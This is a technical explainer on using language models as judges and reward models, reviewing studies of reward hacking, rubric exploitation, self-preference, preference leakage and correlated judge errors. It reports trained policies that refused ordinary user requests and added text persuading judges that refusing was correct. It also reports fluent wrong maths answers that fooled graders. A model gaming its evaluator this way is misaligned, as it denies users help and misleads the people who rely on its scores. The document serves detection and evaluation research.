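The reasoning treats optimisation as picking the best of many random draws from a bell curve. The expected best of *m* draws grows roughly as √(2 log *m*), but a limited number of comparisons can identify the best of only a limited number of candidates. Once *K* exceeds about log *M*, moving further brings no more benefit. Increasing the data from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises the maximum benefit by only about 12 per cent, since √(11.5 ÷ 9.2) ≈ 1.12.

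The rule explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in experiments where policies were optimised against Qwen3 reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and a 70-billion-parameter reward model provided the reference scores. But it describes the best gain that the data could support, so it levels off and doesn't predict how much a policy would lose if it were optimised past that point.

### When the ranking of training methods survives

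A developer may only need to know which training method to use. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) tested whether simulated preferences are good enough to guide that choice. Language models compared pairs of responses to instructions, at about one-fiftieth of the cost of paying people. The team used several methods to train policies on these preferences and had simulated annotators score the results. They then repeated the process with human preferences and scores.

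The two rankings were almost identical, with a Spearman correlation of 0.98. The comparison included some existing models that the team hadn't trained, for which only the scoring differed between the two versions. Without those models, the correlation was still 0.94.

The comparison is good evidence for choosing between methods in simulation. But it used simulated scores to test policies trained on simulated preferences, and human scores to test those trained on human preferences, so it doesn't show how much people would like a policy trained on simulated preferences. Gains could be much smaller when people do the scoring, even if the methods ranked in the same order.

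Dubois and colleagues also found that agreement with people was not enough to make training realistic. GPT-4, prompted as a single annotator, agreed with people 65 per cent of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other (66 per cent). But training on its preferences led to qualitatively different overoptimization results from training on human preferences, because GPT-4's preferences varied less. The team therefore used 13 simulated annotators and randomly reversed a quarter of the preferences during training.

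### Judges that reason before scoring

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether newer judges that write out their reasoning before giving a score are harder to exploit. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models as training judges to reproduce the scores, from 0 to 9, that the test judge, gpt-oss-120b, gave to responses. Some training judges gave only a score, while others reasoned first. Each training judge then supplied the reward for training three policies, built on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B.

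Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge ended up severely reward hacking. Most reached the maximum reward of 9 from the training judge while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. With larger judges, the gpt-oss-120b scores peaked higher and fell later, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge didn't prevent the fall, and neither did adding a KL penalty.

Policies trained with reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters scored highly with both their training judge and gpt-oss-120b. The training judges' agreement with gpt-oss-120b on a fixed set of responses would not have predicted this difference. The table gives that agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level.

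| Training judge | Agreement with test judge | Test judge's scores late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with scoring criteria from the test judge | 89.7 | Low |
| 8B, brief reasoning | 79.9 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning learned by reinforcement learning alone | 86.0 | Low |
| 8B, medium-length reasoning | 86.0 | Mixed |
| 4B, long reasoning copied from the test judge | 85.9 | High |
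| 8B, long reasoning copied from the test judge | 89.3 | High |

Three of these judges had an agreement of about 86, yet training with one led to low scores, with another to mixed scores and with the third to high scores. Training with the judge that had the highest agreement of all led to reward hacking, and a developer who chose a training judge by its agreement on fixed responses could easily have picked it.

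A Llama policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge earned its high scores by refusing ordinary requests and adding text to persuade the judge that refusing was correct. Liu and colleagues found this in all 100 responses they inspected. They rewrote the test judge's instructions to target this behaviour, but the judge, gpt-oss-120b, still didn't detect it.

The exploit also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge not used in training. On Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares two models' responses, the same policy scored 89.6 per cent in creative writing, above Gemini 2.5's 85.2, but only 39.1 per cent on hard prompts. Another policy, trained with a judge that compared two responses instead of scoring one, learned a related exploit and scored 90.8 per cent in creative writing and 86.2 per cent on hard prompts.

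The training judge may have learned the test judge's weaknesses by copying its reasoning. That would explain why reasoning judges trained without examples of that reasoning produced low scores under gpt-oss-120b. It wouldn't by itself explain the success with GPT-4.1, but OpenAI made both models, so they may share some weaknesses.

Liu and colleagues saw the test judge's scores rise slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 training steps and then much faster, which was the one warning sign in the scores. A sudden late improvement might be real, but it is a good reason to read the responses before reporting the gain.

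### Rubrics and the exploitation rate

Developers can try to make a judge harder to exploit by giving it a *rubric*, a list of specific criteria for each prompt. A medical rubric might require the response to name a drug's main side effect and to advise seeing a doctor if symptoms persist. The judge marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward is the total weight of the met criteria divided by the total weight of all criteria.

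In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with rubrics on medical and science questions. In each field, they trained one policy with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 provided the reference scores using the same rubrics.

To track reward hacking, they looked only at criteria that the training judge had just started to credit, meaning criteria marked as met at the current checkpoint but unmet at the previous one, 25 training steps earlier:

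exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject ÷ weight of all newly credited criteria

Suppose the training judge newly credits three criteria, with weights of 5, 3 and 2. All three panel members accept the first and reject the second, and two of them reject the third. Only the second counts as exploitation, so the rate is 3 ÷ 10 = 30 per cent. If a majority were enough to reject a criterion, the rate would be 50 per cent.

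| Measure | Trained with GPT-4o-mini | Trained with GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's agreement with panel before training, medical (%) | 82.9 | 92.1 |
| Judge's agreement with panel before training, science (%) | 75.8 | 92.1 |
| Exploitation rate, medical (%) | 39, rising to 65 | 15 to 21 |
| Exploitation rate, science (%) | 63, rising to 75 | 19 to 28 |
| HealthBench, best checkpoint | 0.293 | 0.319 |
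| HealthBench, final checkpoint | 0.277 | 0.316 |

With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. With GPT-OSS-120B, the two scores stayed close together, and the exploitation rate showed no upward trend. Results were similar on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its improvement, while the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B kept nearly all of its improvement. Exploitation rose about as much in larger policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, also trained with GPT-4o-mini on medical questions.

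The false-credit rate could have risen from 39 to 65 per cent even if the number of false credits had stayed the same. For example, if 39 of 100 new credits were false at first and 39 of 60 were false later, the rate would have risen only because the policy was making less genuine progress. Mahmoud and colleagues say that training also produced more false credits of the same kinds, so slower progress isn't the whole explanation. Anyone using this measure should report the number of false credits as well as the rate.

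Both judges made similar kinds of mistake, although GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. In roughly a third of the mistakes, the judge credited a criterion with several parts when the response met only some of them. A developer could reduce these mistakes by splitting such criteria before training. In another third, the judge gave credit for something the response only implied. In the rest, it gave credit when the response covered the right topic but not the specific point.

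The team also devised a warning sign that doesn't require a second judge. They had the policy write responses with the rubric in view, then measured how likely it would have been to write the same responses without the rubric. This likelihood rises as the policy learns to meet the rubric without seeing it. In all four runs, it had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's score and peaked within 100 training steps of that score's peak. The training judge's own score peaked at or near the end of every run, so it gave no reason to stop early. But because the measure relies on the rubric, it can't detect whether the rubric rewards the wrong things.

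### Whether more accurate judgments train better policies

A judge can also be accurate but give the policy little to learn from. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared judges that marked each criterion true or false with judges that rated it from 0 to 10. They trained two small Qwen policies on scores from Qwen2.5-3B or GPT-OSS-20B, then tested them with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge.

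| Policy | Training judge | Verdict | HealthBench | RaR-Medicine | ResearchQA | RaR-Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | True/false | 0.140 | 0.266 | 0.371 | 0.302 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | Rating | 0.139 | 0.255 | 0.400 | 0.333 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GPT-OSS-20B | True/false | 0.158 | 0.280 | 0.383 | 0.334 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GPT-OSS-20B | Rating | 0.164 | 0.285 | 0.402 | 0.349 |
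| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen2.5-3B | True/false | 0.260 | 0.313 | 0.558 | 0.516 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Rating | 0.252 | 0.315 | 0.555 | 0.505 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | GPT-OSS-20B | True/false | 0.261 | 0.321 | 0.557 | 0.522 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | GPT-OSS-20B | Rating | 0.269 | 0.326 | 0.589 | 0.520 |

Zhang and colleagues found that with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, its ratings led to better policies than its true-or-false verdicts in seven of eight comparisons, even though the ratings were less accurate in all four settings where they measured accuracy. They measured it against the majority view of three stronger models.

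The likely reason is that GRPO learns only from differences in reward within a group of attempts. If two responses partly meet a criterion, a true-or-false judge may give them the same reward, while ratings of 6 and 4 train the policy to prefer the first. Ratings reduced the share of tied responses in all eight combinations of policy, judge and subject.

The advantage of ratings over true-or-false verdicts is modest and depends on the judge. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, ratings raised the test score by an average of 0.011, the same gain as switching from Qwen2.5-3B to GPT-OSS-20B while keeping true-or-false verdicts. With Qwen2.5-3B as the judge, ratings helped in only three of eight comparisons. Many of the differences are no larger than the variation between repeated runs.

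Accuracy and training results did mostly agree when Zhang and colleagues changed the order of the judge's output. Judges that gave a verdict before explaining it were the most accurate in five of eight settings and led to the best policy in 12 of 16. Besides checking accuracy, developers should count how often a judge gives tied rewards and do a short training run with each serious candidate.

### What a stronger judge changes

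The amount of reward hacking might depend on how good the judge is, or on how much better the judge is than the policy. In the second case, a judge that is safe for a small policy will become unsafe as the policy improves.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tested the two explanations with specifications written before each stage of the experiment. The policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, solved school maths problems. The judges saw the problem and the solution but not the correct answer. Wang used the correct answers to measure accuracy exactly, without relying on a second model.

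The next table gives results for the 0.5B policy. AUC is the probability that the judge scores a random right answer above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Before training, Wang fixed each judge's passing score at a level that 80 per cent of right answers reached.

| Judge | AUC before training | Wrong answers accepted at the start (%) | Wrong answers accepted late in training (%) | Policy's accuracy after 150 steps (33% at the start) |
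|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.740 | 45 | 99 | 9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.762 | 45 | 91 | 11 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.829 | 27 | 89 | 21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.842 | 28 | 76 | 30 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.844 | 27 | 86 | 25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.885 | 16 | 47 | 33 |

A stronger judge limited the damage, but no judge detectably improved accuracy. Even the best one ended up accepting nearly half of the wrong answers. These were often fluent solutions with one mistake. In one, every step was right except the last, where the policy added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31.

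The judges do not fully account for the missing improvement. When Wang used the correct answers as the reward, the 1.5B policy gained 5.4 points, but the 0.5B policy still showed no clear gain. The policy training was apparently too short or too weak for the smaller model.

To separate the two explanations, Wang compared two pairs of models, the 0.5B policy with a 3B judge and the 1.5B policy with a 7B judge. The first pair has the larger gap in both size and measured ability, so if the gap explanation were right, its judge should take at least as long to fool. But after about 26 training steps, the first pair's judge accepted half of the wrong answers that it would have rejected before training. The second pair's judge took about 90 steps to reach that point.

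A second comparison gave the same result, which favours the explanation based on the judge's own ability. But Wang acknowledges that 12 combinations of policy and judge are too few to formally separate the two explanations. Nearly all the judges were also larger than their policies. The one smaller judge solved the problems about as well as its policy, so the experiment can't show what happens when a policy is clearly more capable than its judge.

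A judge's size alone was a poor predictor of how many wrong answers it would accept. The three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters came from different families and ended up accepting between 47 and 89 per cent of the wrong answers. A developer who replaces a judge with a larger one from another family should therefore repeat the test on the new judge.

During training, the policies' sampled answers became more accurate in 11 of the 12 combinations, but this was a misleading sign of progress. Wang checked four of these and found that the policies had mostly become less random, giving their most likely answer more often. With the 3B judge, the 1.5B policy's accuracy rose by 23 points when it sampled answers at random, but by only 3.5 points, which could be chance, when it always chose the most likely words. A tester can avoid this confusion by measuring accuracy both ways before and after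 training.

### Predicting exploitation before training

A judge may have a serious flaw that the policy never finds. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict which flaws a policy would exploit. Their judges compared a maths answer with the reference solution, and the team listed 14 kinds of worthless answer that such judges sometimes accept. For each kind, they measured how often the starting policy produced it and how often the judge accepted it. Multiplying the two gives the *exposure*, here expressed per training step:

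exposure = responses per step × share of responses of this kind × share of these that the judge accepts

The training used 256 responses per step. If 2 per cent of responses are of one kind and the judge accepts 60 per cent of them, the exposure is 256 × 0.02 × 0.60 ≈ 3.1 accepted responses per step. If 0.5 per cent are of another kind and the judge accepts 90 per cent of them, the exposure is about 1.2. The policy should exploit the first kind sooner, even though the second kind fools the judge more often when it appears.

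The team trained policies in 36 main runs with seven judges, and a policy exploited its judge in 12 of them. The kind of flaw with the highest exposure was exploited first in all 12 runs, whereas the kind that the judge accepted most often was exploited first in only six. No kind with an exposure below 1.92 was exploited in the main runs. In six further runs, the team chose pairs of flaws for which exposure and one of its two components gave opposite predictions, and the predictions based on exposure were correct in all six.

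The judge's overall accuracy was a poor predictor of whether policies would exploit it. Two of the judges were the fine-tuned verifier that policies had exploited in Huang and colleagues' experiments and the model it was fine-tuned from. The verifier was more accurate, at 97.9 per cent compared with 93.3, but policies exploited it in all three runs on hard problems and exploited the original model in one of three. The verifier accepted two of the worthless kinds of answer far more often than the original did, which gave those kinds a higher exposure.

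The policy exploited the judge only on problems that it rarely solved before training. If a worthless answer is the only one of eight attempts that the judge accepts, its advantage under GRPO is about +2.6. If the judge accepts six of the eight, each accepted answer gets about +0.6. Leaving out the hardest problems at first, or using a stronger judge to check answers to them, may therefore prevent some reward hacking.

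These predictions held for policies that Lyu and colleagues had first fine-tuned on worthless answers of these kinds, to get enough exploitation to study. Before this fine-tuning, the policy produced such answers only 19 times in 174,760 responses, and policies trained without it didn't exploit the judge within 300 steps. The results show that exposure predicts which of several known flaws a policy will end up exploiting, but not how often an ordinary training run will lead to exploitation.

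The method also can't predict an exploit that nobody has listed or that the starting policy almost never produces. The refusals that fooled gpt-oss-120b took hundreds of training steps to develop, so an audit of the starting policy would probably have missed them. Wang tried to predict reward hacking from measurements made before training, but the results on three new judges were inconclusive. An audit before training takes few enough resources to be worthwhile, but it should be repeated on later checkpoints as the policy changes.

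### What a disagreement between two judges can prove

If a policy's score rises with the training judge but not with the test judge, that alone doesn't prove reward hacking. The test judge may be wrong, or the two judges may be measuring different things.

Mahmoud and colleagues found an example of the second possibility when they compared the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B to its starting model. The panel of three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8 per cent of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the starting model on 78.4 per cent when it judged without them. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy scored 1.07 points higher than the starting model for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

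The rubrics probably caused much of this. About 90 per cent of their weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9 per cent went to checking whether claims were true or penalising unwanted content. A policy could therefore raise its score by writing longer answers that mentioned more things. Better judges would apply such a rubric more faithfully, but the policy would still learn to write too much.

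The verdict without rubrics isn't neutral either. The judges had instructions to pay special attention to factual errors and to rank a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate response. These instructions are sensible for medical answers, but they also count against the habits that the rubrics encouraged. The two results show that the verdict depends heavily on the instructions, and people would have to decide which instructions better describe a good answer.

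Human labels can also show how far to trust the test judge. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the models' verdicts with those of medical and science experts, who had marked about 3,200 criteria in each field as met or unmet. They measured agreement using macro-F1, which weights met and unmet verdicts equally.

| Judge | Match with medical experts | Match with science experts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.3 | 74.5 |
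| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.7 | 79.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80.6 | 80.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.9 | 81.3 |

The panel members matched the experts better than GPT-4o-mini did, which supports using them to identify its mistakes. But they were hardly better than GPT-OSS-120B, so when the panel rejected 15 to 28 per cent of the new credits from that model, some of those rejections may have been wrong. The comparison also used responses from GPT-4 models, so it doesn't show how well the panel judges a policy's responses after thousands of attempts to earn a higher reward.

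Agreement between two judges is weaker evidence of good performance than it seems. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, gpt-oss-120b, GPT-4.1, and the training judge all gave high scores to a policy that refused to do what users asked. Disagreement would have been a reason to investigate, but these scores gave the developer little reason to do so.

People should therefore read some of the trained policy's highest-scoring responses even when the judges agree. If 5 per cent of those responses contain an exploit, a random sample of 60 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. Readers will easily recognise a refusal to write an essay, but a fluent solution with one wrong sum may fool them too unless they check the working.

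## Checking that the test judge does not share the training judge's errors

A test judge can expose reward hacking only where its errors differ from the training judge's. Suppose each judge wrongly accepts 10 per cent of bad responses. If their errors are independent, both accept only 1 per cent. If their errors are identical, both accept the same 10 per cent. Most pairs of judges fall somewhere in between, depending on their *error correlation* ρ, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones:

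share of bad responses that both accept = 0.10² + ρ × 0.10 × 0.90

Suppose each judge wrongly accepts 10 per cent of failed runs. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both judges accept 5.5 per cent of failed runs. The test judge then catches 45 per cent of the training judge's false acceptances, compared with 90 per cent if the errors were independent.

Training makes this problem worse because it shifts the policy's output towards bad responses that the training judge accepts. Suppose half of a policy's responses are bad both before and after training, but the share of those bad responses that the training judge accepts rises from 10 to 80 per cent. For simplicity, assume that both judges accept every good response, and that when the training judge accepts a bad response, the test judge is as likely to accept it after training as before.

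| Error correlation | Bad responses the test judge accepts after training (%) | Test judge's score before training | Test judge's score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 55 | 55 |
| 0.5 | 45 | 55 | 72.5 |
| 1 | 80 | 55 | 90 |

When two judges start with the same error rate, the share of a false gain that carries over from the training judge to the test judge equals the correlation between their errors. For example, if the correlation is 0.5 and a policy's score rises 35 points under the training judge without any real improvement, its score rises 17.5 points under the test judge.

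Real policies usually exploit one or two of a judge's weaknesses rather than all its errors evenly. Two judges whose errors have a low average correlation may still share those weaknesses. For example, policies trained on reasoning judges also scored well with GPT-4.1. A tester therefore needs to know why judges share errors as well as how often.

### When the judge wrote the response

One source of dependence is *self-preference*, a judge's tendency to favour its own responses. It matters when the policy and the test judge are built on the same model. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles. Each model then compared its own summaries with summaries by the other models and by people. For any two of the models, the percentages of the time that each preferred its own summaries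 to the other's added up to more than 100, so they couldn't both have been judging quality alone.

Panickssery and colleagues found that GPT-4 could pick out its own summaries 73.5 per cent of the time. When they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own writing, the models' preference for it rose along with their ability to recognise it. The researchers treat this as evidence, though not proof, that recognition causes the preference.

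A judge may also prefer its own responses because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with checkable answers and found that much of stronger models' self-preference was justified. Harmful self-preference, where a judge favours its own wrong answer, persisted mainly on tasks where the judge had performed poorly. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) tested ten recent judges. Kimi K2.6 rated its own responses 1.09 points higher than other models', while Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rated its own 0.90 points lower. The apparent self-preference in these raw scores disappeared once the experiment controlled for other differences.

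Researchers can separate bias from quality with a regression. *Play Favorites* (2025) models the judge's score as follows:

judge's score = β × quality + γ (only if the judge wrote the response) + random error

With β = 0.8 and γ = 0.25, a response with a quality of 0.5 scores 0.65 on average if the judge wrote it and 0.40 if another model did. The estimate of γ can only be as accurate as the measure of quality, which has to come from people or other models.

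Even when we know which response is better, a judge's vote for its own inferior response doesn't prove self-preference. A judge that failed a question may be unable to recognise the right answer, and so may vote for a wrong one whoever wrote it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing the judge's inferior response with an equally inferior one from another model. On the instruction benchmark AlpacaEval, Llama 3.1 8B voted for its own inferior responses with an average probability of 39.1 per cent and for the replacements with 32.3 per cent, which leaves only 6.8 percentage points of self-preference.

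In reruns of four earlier studies, this kind of uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6 per cent of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. Some bias remained, including 22.9 points for Gemma 2 9B on AlpacaEval. The method may also subtract too much, hiding real bias when the replacement contains the same mistake as the judge's own response and the judge favours both for that reason.

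Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found self-preference even with criteria that a program can check, such as whether code passes a unit test. They measured how often each judge passed a criterion that a response had failed, then divided the rate for the judge's own responses by the rate for responses from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 20.2 for GPT-5, 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.8 for the largest Qwen 3 model.

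The ratio of 20.2 sounds worse than it is because its denominator is small. GPT-5 gave the correct verdict 97 per cent of the time, so it rarely passed other models' failures. Even without favouritism, a model that misread a problem while writing the code may misread it again while checking.

For someone testing a trained policy, the cause of a judge's leniency matters less than its effect on the comparison between agents. Leniency towards everyone's wrong answers inflates all scores, and this partly cancels out when the tester subtracts the untrained agent's score, but leniency only towards the judge's own model can make the worse agent score higher. On HealthBench, Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference shifted scores by up to 10 points, enough to change the ranking of leading models.

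### When the policy learned from the judge's relatives

A test judge can favour a policy that it didn't write a word for. Developers often fine-tune a small *student* model on responses written by a larger one, and the student picks up the larger model's style. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, tested whether the larger model then favours its student as a judge. (They are not the team behind *MulFeRL*.)

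They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and fine-tuned a separate copy of Mistral 7B on each set of answers. They did the same with Qwen 2.5 14B. The larger models then judged the students against each other. For two students and their two related judges, the *preference leakage score* averages this quantity over the students:

(win rate from the related judge − mean win rate from both judges) ÷ mean win rate from both judges

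If each judge gives its own student a win rate of 60 per cent and the other judge gives that student 40 per cent, the score is 20 per cent. Because both judges see the same responses, a difference in quality between the students can't produce this score by itself.

The score for the Mistral models trained on data from GPT-4o and Gemini was 23.6 per cent. Li and colleagues then varied how the judge was related to the model that supplied the training data.

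| Relationship between the judge and the data source | Preference leakage score (%) |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6 |
| Source had itself learned from the judge's responses | 19.3 to 22.3 |
| Same series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9 |
| Same company but another series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8 |
| Same model, but it supplied only preferences | 5.2 |

The last row is closest to a pipeline in which the judge supplies a reward, because the student learned from the judge's choices rather than from text the judge wrote. The student learned from a fixed set of preferences, so the 5.2 per cent may understate the problem in reinforcement learning, where a policy can search for the judge's weaknesses over thousands of attempts.

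GPT-4o and Llama showed almost no leakage as a pair, with scores of −0.1 per cent for Mistral students and 1.7 per cent for Qwen students. But the score measures only how differently the two judges rate the students. If GPT-4o and Llama are biased towards the same style, both may overrate both students, and the score will still be close to zero. A score near zero is therefore no evidence that Llama is a safe judge for a policy trained on GPT-4o's responses.

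The judges did about as well as chance at identifying their own students' responses, so recognition is an unlikely explanation. The responses did carry a detectable signature, since a small classifier trained to identify the right student out of three did so 82.4 per cent of the time. When another model rewrote the responses to remove their style, the score fell from 17.5 to 9.0 per cent for GPT and Gemini, but only from 18.8 to 14.6 per cent for Llama and Gemini.

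The main experiment has no human verdicts, so it can't show which judge was right. In a follow-up with human labels, GPT-4 compared responses from its students, such as Vicuna, with those of other models. Its rate of wrongly preferring the student was 17.8 points higher than its rate of wrongly preferring the other model. Telling GPT-4 in the prompt to avoid the bias didn't help (18.3 points), but adjusting its scores with a separate set of examples lowered the difference to 7.3 points.

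### When unrelated models make the same mistakes

Models from different companies often make the same errors, so choosing a judge from another company may not avoid either problem. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on a second leaderboard, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Some agreement above chance is expected, because question writers try to make wrong options tempting, but some pairs of models agreed far more than others.

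In the first set, two models from the same company agreed on errors only 2.2 percentage points more often than otherwise similar models from different companies. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, they agreed on errors about 13.5 points more often. Choosing the most accurate judge from another company may therefore do little to make its errors independent of the training judge's. In the second set, which included many small open models, company and architecture mattered more.

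*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) also found that when models got a legal question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

Shared errors distort grading because a judge accepts a wrong answer that it would have given itself. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine judges mark free-text answers without seeing the correct ones. One of them, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71 per cent of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as right and 67 per cent of Llama-3.1-70B's. On multiple-choice versions of the same questions, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41 per cent of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51 per cent, so the judge had ranked the less accurate model higher.

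The preference extended to similar models outside the judge's family. After adjusting for accuracy, the correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the score it received ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. Goel and colleagues also found that errors became more alike as models became more capable. They acknowledge that these correlations, measured on multiple-choice questions, don't prove that similarity causes the higher scores.

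### Agreement that comes from being right

Two good judges should agree, so a high rate of agreement is no evidence of a shared bias. If two independent judges are each right 90 per cent of the time, they give the same verdict 82 per cent of the time, nearly always because both are right. Goel and colleagues correct for this by measuring how far agreement exceeds what the judges' accuracy predicts:

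similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

If these two judges agreed 91 per cent of the time, their similarity would be (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18 = 0.5. Goel and colleagues' full measure also uses the probabilities that models assign to each answer, and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

This correction still relies on the answer key. If a label is wrong, every accurate judge will appear to make the same error. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested three current models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, on 400 pairs of responses from RewardBench, a benchmark for judges. Each model picked the labelled winner 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Wrong labels may have raised that correlation.

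Suppose instead that the three judges were independent and 96 per cent accurate, and that 4 per cent of the labels were wrong. The judges would appear to be about 92 per cent accurate, and their apparent errors would have a correlation of about 0.46. A small number of bad labels could therefore produce most of the measured dependence. Hossain and colleagues found that the correlation hardly changed when they reversed up to 10 per cent of the labels at random, but they report this for ten weaker judges with an accuracy of about 63 per cent. Those judges make so many errors of their own that bad labels affect the correlation much less.

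A better-tested objection is that judges might err together simply because some items are hard for everyone. Adjusting for how hard each item was for the weaker models left the correlation between leading models almost unchanged. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, reached a similar conclusion using items that 100 people had labelled. When he shuffled each judge's errors among items with similar levels of human disagreement, the average correlation was 0.06, compared with 0.39 before shuffling.

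### What a panel of judges adds

If one test judge might share the training judge's errors, an obvious response is to use several. The value of a panel depends on the average error correlation between its members, which gives an *effective number* of independent judges:

effective number = number of judges ÷ (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation)

Kohli's nine judges came from seven model families. With an average correlation of 0.391, they were equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this number above 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered it to 1.9, because the best judges tended to fail on the same items. Asking judges to reason before giving a verdict also raised the correlation, to 0.46.

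In Kohli's task, judges decided whether one sentence follows from another. The panel's majority was right on 72.0 per cent of the items in one dataset and 77.7 per cent in another, while the best single judges scored 71.8 and 84.2 per cent. This comparison favours the single judge, because identifying the best one requires labelled data. Kohli notes that PoLL, an earlier proposal for panels, compared them with a typical judge, which panels do tend to beat.

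When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time. Judges this accurate would almost never all be wrong together if their errors were independent. Some of these "errors" may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences. Disagreement was still a useful warning, because the majority was right on only 63.1 per cent of the items on which the judges disagreed.

Hossain and colleagues' results for RewardBench show why the effective number shouldn't decide the choice of panel.

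| Panel | Average accuracy of a judge (%) | Error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of the majority (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66 | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5 |
| Three Gemini models | 87 | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3 |
| All of the above | 78 | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5 |

A panel of weak and strong judges had more than twice the effective number of judges as the panel of three judges from different companies, but its majority vote was slightly less accurate. On a second dataset, about safety, the mixed panel did better, at 71.3 per cent compared with 68.0. Weak judges make different errors from strong ones, but also many more, so they may be more useful for flagging responses to inspect than for outvoting a strong judge.

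Panels reduce the effect of individual judges' quirks. In Pombal and colleagues' experiments, a majority vote of judges from five model families lowered self-preference without removing it. But a panel can't correct an error that most of its members share. In the Colombian law test, at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3 per cent. The best single model was right on 90.5 per cent.

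Panels can also make a gain look more certain than it is. Ten votes on each of 100 pairs of responses are not 1,000 independent observations. When Hossain and colleagues counted every vote as independent, up to 28 per cent of their comparisons appeared statistically significant even though a test that counted each pair once found no significant difference.

### Testing a pair of judges on the trained policy

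A tester should start with judges that are unrelated to the training judge, to the model the policy was built on, and to any model whose responses the policy learned from. Judges from different companies may still make the same errors, so the tester should then measure how strongly each candidate's errors correlate with the training judge's, using responses from the trained policy rather than a standard benchmark.

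Suppose people label a sample of these responses and find 100 bad ones. The training judge accepts 40 of them, the test judge accepts 20, and both accept 16. Independent judges would both accept about 8. The correlation is:

ρ = (0.16 − 0.40 × 0.20) ÷ √(0.40 × 0.60 × 0.20 × 0.80) ≈ 0.41

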